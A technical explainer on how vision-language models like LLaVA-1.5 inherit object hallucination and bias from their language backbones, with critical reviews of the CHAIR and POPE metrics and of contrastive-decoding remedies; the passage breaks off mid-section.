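# How vision-language models inherit hallucination and bias from their language models, and why this is hard to measure

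## How a vision-language model is built on a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most developers build one from existing parts. They start with a language model, a network that has learned to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. They attach a second network that turns images into numbers, then train the two to work together. The language model, called the backbone, produces every word of the VLM's answer.

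Language models state falsehoods, follow stereotypes about groups of people, and express more confidence than their accuracy warrants. A VLM might inherit all of these faults from its language model, or the image might correct some of them. The outcome depends partly on how the VLM's parts are connected.

### From the picture to the answer

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its design is simple and hallucination researchers have used it heavily. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from a vision encoder, a backbone and a projector, as described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. The backbone is Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama 2. The projector is a small network that connects the two.

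Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dining table and types "Is there a chair in this picture?" The software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder then outputs a vector for each square, a list of numbers that summarises the square's contents in the context of the rest of the picture.

Vicuna cannot use these vectors as they stand. Its own input also consists of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), but they follow a different code. The projector converts one code into the other. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the projector was a single matrix:

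H = W · Z, where Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g the encoder, Z the encoder's output, W the matrix, and H the resulting "visual tokens", which have the same dimensions as word tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaces W with a two-layer network. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports 24 layers in the encoder before this network and 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna after it.

The backbone then receives one long sequence, the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … x_L is the product of these steps:

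p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The answer to a yes-or-no question depends almost entirely on the first factor, the probability of "Yes" against that of "No". The image appears in the formula, but the probability does not have to depend on it. If "Yes" receives 0.8, the cause may be a chair leg somewhere in the visual tokens, or it may be that chairs usually come with tables, and the output is the same either way. Grounding is the degree to which the answer depends on what the image shows. The language prior is the answer the model favours from the text alone.

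### What each stage of training changes

LLaVA-1.5 went through two stages of training after its developers had joined the parts.

| Stage | Data | Vision encoder | Projector | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | 558,000 image-caption pairs | frozen | changes | frozen |
| Visual instruction tuning | 665,000 samples | frozen | changes | changes |

In the alignment stage, the model receives a picture with a request to describe it briefly, and training adjusts the projector until the frozen Vicuna gives a high probability to the real caption. Vicuna's weights change only during instruction tuning, which uses a mixture of visual questions and answers, region descriptions, conversations about images, and 40,000 conversations without images.

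A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote 158,000 of the samples in that mixture without access to the pictures. Liu and colleagues gave it captions and the coordinates of labelled objects from COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs, and had it write as though it were looking at the scene. Any object that GPT-4 invented entered the training data as a correct answer.

The two stages took about 26 hours on eight graphics processors, a small amount of training for a language model that had already been trained on far more text. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* that image-text datasets remain much smaller than the text corpora used to train language models. Developers differ in how much of the language model they update. Some tune all of its weights, while others tune a small added set. In InstructBLIP, an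 early rival of LLaVA, only the connecting module was tuned and the language model was left unchanged.

A fault counts as inherited if the language model had it before any image training and the vision-language model still has it afterwards. Researchers can check this for LLaVA-1.5 because Vicuna, the language model it was built on, is available separately, so they can ask both models the same question.

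### Models that train on images from the start

The check is harder for models that their developers call "natively multimodal", a label with more than one meaning. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to all multimodal models except those that join finished parts through a shallow projector. That includes Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5, which have separate vision encoders but feed the encoders' output into a jointly trained backbone. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies the label to a whole family of models, most of which use a frozen vision encoder.

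The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is native in a stricter sense. Google DeepMind trained it from scratch without an encoder, and image patches pass through a single matrix into the network. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling also has no encoder. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), a 19-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, handles text, images and video in one network. These models are still exceptions. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretrained encoder attached to a pretrained language model as the dominant design.

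A model trained from scratch on both text and images has no earlier text-only version, so strictly speaking it has nothing to inherit. "Inherit" can still be used loosely for a regularity that the model learned from the text in its training data and now applies to images. The training data usually includes plenty of text. For example, the experimental models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) learned from 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a training objective that scores the model only on its predictions of text tokens, even when images surround them.

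Something like the old division between vision encoder and language model also reappears inside these networks. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B the same COCO photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones. The model's internal representation of the image hardly changed with the caption through the first 12 of its 48 layers, then diverged quickly. The early layers thus behave like a vision encoder, although the model was built without a separate one. Researchers can therefore still ask whether an error arose in these layers or later, but they cannot test the language side as it was before training on images.

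### Three faults, without and with an image

In text-only models, hallucination covers two failures, which Bai and colleagues call factuality and faithfulness. The output may contradict verifiable facts, or it may depart from the user's instructions or the material supplied. An image adds a further standard, whether the text matches the picture, and most VLM research concerns that one. Bai and colleagues sort mismatches by whether the model gets the object itself wrong, an attribute such as its colour, or a relation between objects. Researchers have most often studied object hallucination, in which the model says that an object is in the image when it is not. The standards can conflict when, for example, someone has turned a watermelon's rind orange in a photograph. "The rind is green" would then be factually correct about watermelons in general but would not match the picture.

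The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also makes a distinction that matters for scoring, between claims about a picture that are definitely wrong and claims that cannot be verified from the picture, such as what lies outside the frame.

Social bias means systematic differences in output that follow stereotypes about groups of people. A researcher can look for it in a text-only model by changing a name or pronoun in the prompt and comparing the replies. With a VLM, the researcher can keep the wording fixed and change the person in the photograph, so the prompt doesn't need to mention the group. This is difficult because photographs of different people also tend to differ in other ways, such as clothing, lighting or background.

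Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model assigns 80 per cent confidence to a set of answers, 80 per cent of them are right. Confidence can be computed from the token probabilities above or stated in the model's output, as in "fairly sure". When the input includes an image, confidence has to reflect uncertainty about both the world and what the image shows. A calibrated VLM should be less confident when the photograph is blurred, and much less confident when there is no photograph.

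### Three routes to a chair that is not there

When a VLM reports a chair beside a table and there is no chair in the image, people often attribute the error to "language priors". The phrase covers causes that need quite different remedies.

Vicuna, the language model backbone, may have learned to associate dining tables with chairs from text, before it processed any images. Such an association is an inherited prior. *LanP* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these priors are often useful. For example, a platform and rails help to identify a train blurred by motion. A prior becomes a problem when it outweighs clear visual evidence.

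The association may instead come from the image-text data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared the objects that four early VLMs hallucinated with object frequencies in COCO, the source of most of the models' tuning data. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among COCO's ten most common. In pictures of a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. These results are consistent with a prior learned from the tuning data but do not prove it, because objects common in COCO are also common in text.

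The term "language prior" can cause the same confusion in older work. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that the captioning systems that hallucinated most tended to make errors a language model would predict, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. But they had trained that language model on COCO captions, and the captioners weren't built on a pretrained language model. The prior in that study came from image captions, and the priors found in early visual question answering came from patterns in the datasets' questions and answers.

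A user can also prompt a hallucination by asking about an absent object as if it were there, for example "What colour is the chair?" when the image has no chair. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a test designed to separate this effect from other causes of hallucination. On images with COCO labels, the model Qwen2-VL-7B was right about 92.5 per cent of objects that were present, 97.9 per cent of random absent objects and 86.8 per cent of plausible absent ones. When the question presupposed a plausible absent object, the model rejected the false assumption only 59.3 per cent of the time. Molmo-7B-D was right about 61.2 per cent of plausible absent objects and rejected the false assumption 29.1 per cent of the time.

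HalluScope isolates the effect of the user's assumption well, but it does not distinguish inherited associations from those learned from image-text data, since both would lower the score on plausible but absent objects. A VLM's tendency to accept the user's assumption may also be partly inherited from its language model, because text-only models accept false premises too.

### Scoring captions with CHAIR

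Much of the evidence on object hallucination rests on two scores. Rohrbach and colleagues devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) for free descriptions. A program picks out every word in a caption that names one of 80 COCO object types, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as "person". It then checks each object against the image's labels and its human-written captions. There are two versions of the score:

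CHAIRᵢ = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

In the paper's example, a system captions a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, but the photograph has no bench, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1. Another system writes "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scores 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5 and CHAIRₛ is 1/2. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, scored the caption with the bench higher, 0.87 to 0.54.

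CHAIR does not count an invented lamp, because lamps are not among its 80 object types, and a model can get the best score, zero, by mentioning very little. The score also depends on the prompt's wording. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words and CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent. Researchers now often ask for detailed descriptions, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows up to 512 tokens. CHAIR figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match.

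### Scoring yes-or-no answers with POPE

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It asks "Is there a chair in the image?" and reads off the yes or no. Each image gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three draws:

- random: any absent object;
- popular: the absent objects most frequent in the whole dataset;
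- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture.

A photograph shows a person at a dining table with a cup and a bowl, but no chair. POPE's questions might cover the person, the table and the cup, plus three objects that are absent. The random draw might add a giraffe, skis and a toilet, and the adversarial draw a chair, a fork and a bottle. If the VLM answers yes for the three real objects and the chair, and no otherwise, it gets all six questions right on the random set. On the adversarial set, its accuracy is 5/6. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are right, is 3/4, and its recall, the share of real objects it confirms, is 3/3. The headline score, F1, combines precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 1.75 = 0.86.

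A model that answers yes to every question has a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 67 per cent, even though it has not distinguished present objects from absent ones. Several early VLMs behaved much like this. The original LLaVA answered yes to 99.1 per cent of adversarial questions and had an F1 of 67.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of yes-or-no examples in its training. A model that says yes to a giraffe as readily as to a chair is hardly relying on an association between chairs and tables. After short-answer questions were added to the training mixture, among other changes, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 reached F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 per cent on the three draws.

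The same problem weakens Li and colleagues' case that POPE is stable. They rephrased the question four ways and LLaVA's F1 barely changed, but F1 can change little when a model nearly always answers yes. Their comparison with captions is better evidence. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its own captions.

POPE is still widely used, commonly as the set of 27,000 questions over three image collections described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). Its results depend heavily on which absent objects the questions name. LLaVA-1.5 scores well on POPE's adversarial questions, but on HalluScope, which uses the one absent object most strongly tied to the scene, it was right about only 54.6 per cent of plausible absent objects. Part of the gap arises because POPE's F1 score also counts correct answers about objects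 that are present. Both CHAIR and POPE also treat COCO's labels as correct, though some are wrong.

Neither score identifies the source of an invented chair, and researchers hold three views about it. The first is that the language model backbone has strong priors, and the image influences the output too weakly to override them. The second is that the vision encoder loses or blurs details needed for the answer, and the backbone fills them in by guessing. The third is that the data and objectives used to train the two together teach the model to assert things it cannot make out in the image.

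## The view that the language model is the source

The case for blaming the language model starts with its training. After long training on text, it receives little training on images, so a picture may not be enough to change what it would have written without one. In *NoLan*, for example, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model put their number at seven. It gave the same answer without the picture.

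If priors like this are the main cause of hallucination, image training must leave the backbone largely unchanged, and the VLM's wrong answers should resemble those it gives without a picture. The encoder must have encoded the scene correctly in those cases, since otherwise the encoder is at fault. Weakening the priors should also remove errors. Researchers have tested all of these points, mostly on LLaVA-1.5.

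### What survives training on images

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads of language models with those of the VLMs built on them, to find out which heads carry information about whether an answer agrees with the material the model was given. An attention head is a unit inside a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it on. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all.

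They gave the model a context, a question and an answer that was either right or made up. In one example the context places a mountain in the Lake District National Park and the answer places it in the Yorkshire Dales. At the last token of the answer they recorded each head's output, a vector x, and trained a simple classifier on it:

p(answer is right) = σ(θ · x)

θ is a set of weights learned for that head alone, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They trained the classifier on four-fifths of the examples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for five different splits. The average test accuracy is the head's Truth Score. Half of the answers were right, so a score of 0.5 means the head carries no usable signal. A score of 0.8 means the classifier can use the head's output to correctly label four in five answers as right or made-up.

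Doing this for every head gives each model a profile of scores. Choi and colleagues then correlated the profiles of pairs of models.

| Models compared | Test material | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and the VLMs built on it (Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families) | same dataset | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and the LLaVA models built on it | different datasets | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model | different datasets | 0.04 to 0.08 |

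The highest correlations partly reflect the set-up. In two of the three same-dataset comparisons, the VLM received only text, or text with a black image. A VLM given such input does much the same task as its backbone, so the two should agree closely. The correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 are better evidence, because there the language model judged answers about written passages while the VLM judged answers about images.

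The comparison with Mistral is less informative than it seems, because separately trained networks don't necessarily place similar heads in the same position. The fifth head of layer 12 in one need not correspond to the fifth head of layer 12 in the other. When Choi and colleagues rotated one model's internal representations to align with the other's, the correlation between Vicuna and Mistral rose from 0.10 to 0.31. Unrelated models therefore seem to have partly similar heads in different places, whereas a VLM inherits its backbone's arrangement of heads.

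The weights also change little. Choi and colleagues measured the distance between two models' attention weights with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences. The average distance was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Most of the change was in the early layers, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the high-scoring heads persist because they are in later layers. The evidence for this is weak, because 80 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's 20 highest-scoring heads lie in layers 10 to 31, which make up 69 per cent of the network anyway. A small change in weights can also have large effects. This one, together with a new projector, turned a text-only chat model into one that describes photographs.

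A more practical test of inheritance is whether scores measured on the language model are of any use in the VLM. Choi and colleagues' method, TruthProbe, multiplies the output of every head by

g = 1 + λ · norm(S)

where S is the head's Truth Score, norm rescales it relative to the other heads in the layer, and λ sets the strength. Heads with high scores then count for more. With scores taken from Vicuna, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained an invented object fell from 23.0 to 17.4 per cent. Scores taken from LLaVA-1.5 itself lowered it only to 21.6 per cent. This is a striking result for inheritance, although Choi and colleagues do not report how many real objects the captions still named.

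The effect on POPE's yes-or-no questions was smaller. Accuracy on COCO photographs rose from 87.7 to 88.3 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT and from 87.6 to 88.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, but fell from 86.9 to 86.7 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. Random multipliers lowered accuracy for both LLaVA models, so the choice of heads matters. The gains came mainly from recall. On another image collection, A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 87.8 to 90.1 per cent, but its accuracy fell because it also answered "yes" for more objects that were absent.

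Truth Scores measure how a model uses the context it receives. They show that image training preserves the backbone's internal organisation, including the parts that track evidence, but they do not show that the VLM inherits the backbone's errors. An inherited ability to follow the context should, if anything, help a VLM to resist its priors. Vicuna does have faults that a VLM could inherit. On HaluEval, a text benchmark in which a model must tell factual answers from hallucinated ones, it was right 38.9 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Choi and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers a VLM gives about images are ones that its backbone already favoured.

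### Wrong answers and answers without a picture

Ren and colleagues came closer to that question. They took POPE's questions about COCO photographs, with absent objects drawn at random, and ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on each question with and without the photograph. They then measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

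Here p is the distribution over possible next tokens with the image and q the distribution without it. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated. With p and q exchanged, the divergence was also higher for correct answers, at 0.58 against 0.28. Ren and colleagues conclude that the backbone's priors dominate the output when the model hallucinates.

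The result fits that explanation, but it could also arise because hesitant answers are more often wrong. Suppose the text-only distribution is split evenly between yes and no. A confident answer with the image, 95 per cent to 5, then has a divergence of 0.49 from it, and a hesitant answer, 60 to 40, has a divergence of 0.02. Wrong answers would therefore lie closer to the text-only distribution. LLaVA's text-only answers to these questions are in fact close to chance. They were right 47.6 per cent of the time, and the reported precision and recall imply that about 48 per cent of them were yes.

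A text-only POPE question also cannot reveal the associations that the theory relies on. Without the photograph, "Is there a chair in the image?" gives the model no dining table or other context from which to infer a chair. Its answer can reflect how common chairs are, or a tendency to say yes, but not the association between tables and chairs.

Captions are a better place to look for such links, because the words already written describe the scene. Ren and colleagues measured the divergence at successive positions in LLaVA's free-form answers to 60 open-ended questions. It fell unevenly from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, so the picture had less effect on the next word as the answer went on. This supports the view that the model comes to rely on text, though many of the later tokens are words such as "the" and "of", which are easy to predict without the picture.

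The comparison also cannot show that a prior is inherited, because the text-only runs used LLaVA's own tuned language decoder and not the original Vicuna.

### Whether the encoder had seen correctly

Ren and colleagues also tested the vision encoder by itself. For each question that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, they turned the object's name into a phrase such as "A photo of a chair" and passed it through CLIP's text encoder. They compared the resulting vector with CLIP's vector for the image and took a high similarity to mean the object was present. CLIP achieved 83.01 per cent accuracy, 83.71 per cent precision and 98.33 per cent recall. Ren and colleagues infer that the encoder can detect the objects and that the error arises later.

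The three scores together imply something quite different about the absent objects. Take "present" as the positive class, the one that precision and recall refer to, and let P be the share of questions whose object really is in the picture. Then, as shares of the whole sample:

- objects correctly called present: 0.9833 P
- objects missed: 0.0167 P
- absent objects wrongly called present: 0.9833 P × (1 ÷ 0.8371 − 1) = 0.1913 P

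The last two make up all of CLIP's errors, which are 0.1699 of the sample because its accuracy is 83.01 per cent. So 0.2080 P = 0.1699, which makes P 0.817 and leaves 0.183 of the sample as absent objects. CLIP wrongly called an absent object present in 0.1913 × 0.817 = 0.156 of the sample, which is 85 per cent of the absent objects.

A sample of 512 questions reproduces the published scores exactly if CLIP recognised 411 of 418 present objects and wrongly labelled 80 of 94 absent ones as present. On that sample, a program that ignored the picture and always answered "present" would have scored 81.6 per cent, against CLIP's 83.0.

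The derivation depends on which class is the positive one, which Ren and colleagues do not specify. Their other results indicate fairly clearly that it is "present". POPE's random COCO set has 3,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present. LLaVA's ordinary precision of 92.13 per cent and recall of 72.80 per cent on that set imply 408 wrong "no" answers and 93 wrong "yes" answers. Present objects account for 81 per cent of these errors, which is close to the P of 82 per cent derived above. If "absent" were the positive class, the sample would have to contain about 418 wrong "yes" answers, more than four times as many as LLaVA gave.

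So most of the sample consists of objects that LLaVA overlooked. Only the 94 absent objects are hallucinations in the usual sense, and CLIP made the same mistake on 80 of them. The test therefore doesn't support the claim that the encoder was right when LLaVA invented an object. It also doesn't prove that the encoder caused these errors, because CLIP's answers depend on the cut-off chosen for its similarity score, and a low cut-off would label nearly every object "present", as happened here. CLIP's single vector for the whole image also differs from the 576 vectors that LLaVA receives.

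Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the visual information reaches the language model in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They trained a linear classifier on LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal state at each layer to predict whether the object in the question was really in the picture. The classifier succeeded from layer 8 onwards, well before the model settles on an answer. The language model therefore often holds the relevant information and could use it. However, a classifier that succeeds over thousands of questions may still fail on the few hundred that LLaVA gets wrong, so this result also does not show that LLaVA held the information in those cases.

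### Subtracting the text-only answer

If the prior causes the error, removing the prior should correct it. Contrastive decoding attempts this without any retraining. The model runs twice, once normally and once on an input meant to bring out its priors, and the second result counts against the first. In NoLan, Ren and colleagues' version, the second run has no image. The calculation uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

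new logits = (1 + a) × logits with the image − a × text-only logits

The number a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a is 1 and someone asks whether a photograph of a dining table contains a chair.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Text only | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| New logits | 2 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.2 = 3.0 |

Before the correction, the model gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent against "no". Afterwards the probability is 38 per cent, so the answer flips to "no". With a = 1, the answer stays "yes" only if its lead over "no" with the image is more than half its lead without the image, and here 0.4 is less than half of 1.3. The calculation is the same whether or not there is a chair. If there isn't one, the flip removes a hallucination, but if a chair is half hidden by the tablecloth, it makes a right answer wrong. When the prior is right, as it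 often is, the correction pushes the model away from the right answer.

A second version, NoLan-Plus, adjusts the strength of the correction for each token. It averages the two KL divergences between the runs to get γ, then sets the strength to a = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1). The correction is stronger when the two outputs are more alike, up to a maximum of 1.6. The adjustment is slight in practice, since a would be about 1.59 for hallucinated answers and 1.45 for correct ones at the average divergences that Ren and colleagues report.

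In the reported results, NoLan-Plus raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs from 83.3 to 87.1 per cent with random absent objects, from 81.9 to 85.8 with popular ones and from 79.0 to 83.8 with adversarial ones. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions with free-form answers, the hallucination rate fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

Other methods differ mainly in how they alter the second run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the best known, adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction such as "You are a confused object detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the visual tokens that seem least informative.

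### Why the scores rise

A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is how the model picks its words. In Ren and colleagues' baseline the model samples, choosing each word at random in proportion to its probability. The alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable word. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, when asked whether a photograph contained a cell phone, gave "No" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent. Greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, "No", while sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven.

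VCD, ICD and SID all use a safeguard called the adaptive plausibility constraint, which discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top word's. In this example the top word's probability is 91.2 per cent, so the cutoff is 9.1 per cent. "Yes" falls below it and is discarded, so the sampled answer is always right, even without the subtraction. Yin and colleagues applied the constraint alone, with no second run, to LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, another image collection. On adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 75.1 to 76.3 per cent, nearly all of the gain from full VCD, which reached 76.4. On random questions, it rose from 83.8 to 85.4 per cent, a little over half of the gain from full VCD, which reached 86.6.

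NoLan has no such constraint, but its subtraction can have the same effect. If the text-only run gives both answers equal logits, setting a to 1 doubles the gap between the two logits. The probability of "Yes" then falls from 8.8 to 0.9 per cent, so sampling almost always gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested NoLan. But Ren and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both report percentages for the same 3,000 COCO questions, with absent objects chosen at random, and these can be converted into numbers of errors.

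| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 93 | 408 |
| Sampling with NoLan-Plus | 32 | 358 |
| Greedy decoding, no correction | about 32 | about 356 |

NoLan-Plus made almost exactly the same errors as greedy decoding alone. The results were also close on the popular and adversarial sets, where greedy decoding reached 85.8 and 83.6 per cent in Yin and colleagues' experiments and NoLan-Plus reached 85.8 and 83.8. The figures come from two research groups whose prompts may differ, but they suggest that removing a prior explains little of NoLan's gain on this model.

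A second cause of the gains is a shift in the balance between yes and no answers. Yin and colleagues isolated this effect by using greedy decoding throughout. On random COCO questions, where half of the objects are present, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes only 39.2 per cent of the time. VCD raised that share to 46.4 per cent and accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On adversarial GQA questions, the model already answered yes too often, 54.0 per cent of the time. VCD raised that share to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

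Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture to bring out hallucinated objects, then subtracts the resulting answer distribution to remove them. But with the noised COCO pictures the model mostly answered no, and subtracting a distribution that leans towards no pushes the result towards yes, the reverse of the intended effect. Yin and colleagues got similar gains from two tricks unrelated to hallucination. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the random COCO questions to 87.6 per cent, and changing near-ties to yes raised it to 89.6, one point more than VCD.

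NoLan, a method for reducing object hallucination, can also shift the balance between missed and invented objects. On the random COCO questions, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the benchmark's headline score, from 83.7 to 88.6 per cent. Recall rose from 67.9 to 83.7 per cent, but precision fell from 99.2 to 92.9 per cent. The model invented 96 objects instead of 8, a twelvefold increase, but accuracy still rose because it missed only 245 objects instead of 481.

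Bendre and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. If VCD works as intended, it should push false yes answers away from yes more strongly than true ones. The researchers took the questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B had said yes, 257 about absent objects and 3,453 about present ones, and ranked the answers by how strongly VCD pushed them away from yes. A randomly chosen false yes ranked above a randomly chosen true one with probability 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. VCD pushed 96.5 per cent of the false answers further towards yes.

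ICD and SID did somewhat better in this ranking, at 0.639 and 0.691, but neither made a useful correction. ICD pushed against a false yes by an average of 0.17 logits, while yes typically led no by 3.16. SID pushed both true and false answers towards yes, though it pushed the false ones less strongly. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the procedure with one constant, added to every question regardless of the picture. The best constant gave 86.86 per cent accuracy, higher than any of the three methods and than plain greedy decoding, which reached 85.49 per cent.

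Captions are a fairer test because a method can't improve its score on them by shifting the balance of yes and no answers. When LLaVA-1.5-7B generated captions by sampling, 57.4 per cent of them contained an invented object. The figure was 57.2 per cent with VCD, 53.4 per cent with the plausibility constraint alone and 50.0 per cent with greedy decoding. It was 51.4 per cent when Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced VCD's correction with random noise matched to the correction's overall statistics.

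These studies show that better scores under contrastive decoding are poor evidence for the language-prior theory. They leave open whether priors cause hallucination, since a method can fail to remove a real cause. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) appeared several months after Yin and colleagues' paper but still follows the criticised practice of sampling outputs and comparing them with regular decoding and VCD.

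### Looking for the prior inside the network

In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point where a prior overrides the image. In each layer of the backbone, attention brings in information from other tokens, including the visual ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Earlier research on language models found that feed-forward networks store factual knowledge, so they could plausibly store a prior too.

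Guo and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 adversarial POPE questions. They converted the model's internal state into scores for the possible answers before and after each part of each layer. They then calculated how much each part raised the correct answer's score relative to the wrong answer's, so a positive number means the part moved the model towards the correct answer.

| LLaVA's answer | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16 to 22 |
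|---|---|---|---|
| Right (40 questions) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| Wrong (10 questions) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

Attention pushed answers towards the truth in both groups, while the feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 pushed the wrong answers further from it. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention collects the visual evidence and that these feed-forward networks introduce the language prior.

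This claim rests on only ten wrong answers, and the measurement is ambiguous. A layer that only amplifies whichever answer is already ahead would score positive on every question the model gets right and negative on every question it gets wrong, even if the layer contained no prior. The same layers also contribute most to correct answers, which is odd for a source of error. A comparison with text-only runs could have shown whether these layers push towards the answer the model gives without a picture. Bendre and colleagues tested the same model on 9,000 questions and could already detect the mistaken "yes" at layer 12, which also fits poorly with a late override.

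FADE, the remedy that Guo and colleagues propose, multiplies the feed-forward output of a chosen layer by 1 − α. For POPE they used layer 18 and an α of 0.6, which removes 60 per cent of that output. They compared it with greedy decoding, so sampling noise cannot account for the results, but the gains are modest. On adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 85.1 to 85.2 per cent on COCO and fell from 80.4 to 79.5 per cent on A-OKVQA. The share of its captions with an invented object fell from 49.8 to 46.6 per cent, but the captions also named slightly fewer of the real objects, 78.7 per cent instead of 80.6. InstructBLIP improved much more. Its share fell from 63.4 to 49.2 per cent, and its captions named almost as many real objects as before. For InternVL3-8B, a newer model, the share rose from 29.2 to 31.0 per cent. The best α also varied widely, from 1.0 for captions to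 0.02 for a broad test of perception. If these layers mainly held a harmful prior, one would expect weakening them to help more consistently.

Guo and colleagues' experiments also include the best result for contrastive decoding against a greedy baseline. With Qwen3-VL-8B, VCD cut the share of captions containing an invented object from 57.4 to 26.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues do not report how many real objects those captions named, so the model may have described less. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD raised that share from 49.8 to 58.6 per cent in the same experiments.

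Even a prior that has been precisely located in LLaVA-1.5's feed-forward networks may not have been inherited from the language model, because visual instruction tuning changed those networks too. Comparing VLMs that differ only in their language model is a more direct test of inheritance.

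## The view that vision is the source

A language model can only use the visual information it receives. If the vision encoder turns a shadow beside a table into vectors that resemble those of a chair, a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether there is a chair has interpreted its input correctly, and weakening its priors would not fix the error. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, call such errors visual-origin hallucinations. They argue that researchers have overlooked these errors by concentrating on long captions, where priors have more influence than in a yes-or-no answer.

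### Signs of misperception

Xu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B ten POPE-style questions about each of a set of COCO photographs. They labelled a photograph "hallucinated" if the model got any of the ten wrong. For 500 photographs of each kind, they then compared the model's vector for the image, v, with its vector for the correct caption, t:

similarity = (v · t) ÷ (|v| × |t|)

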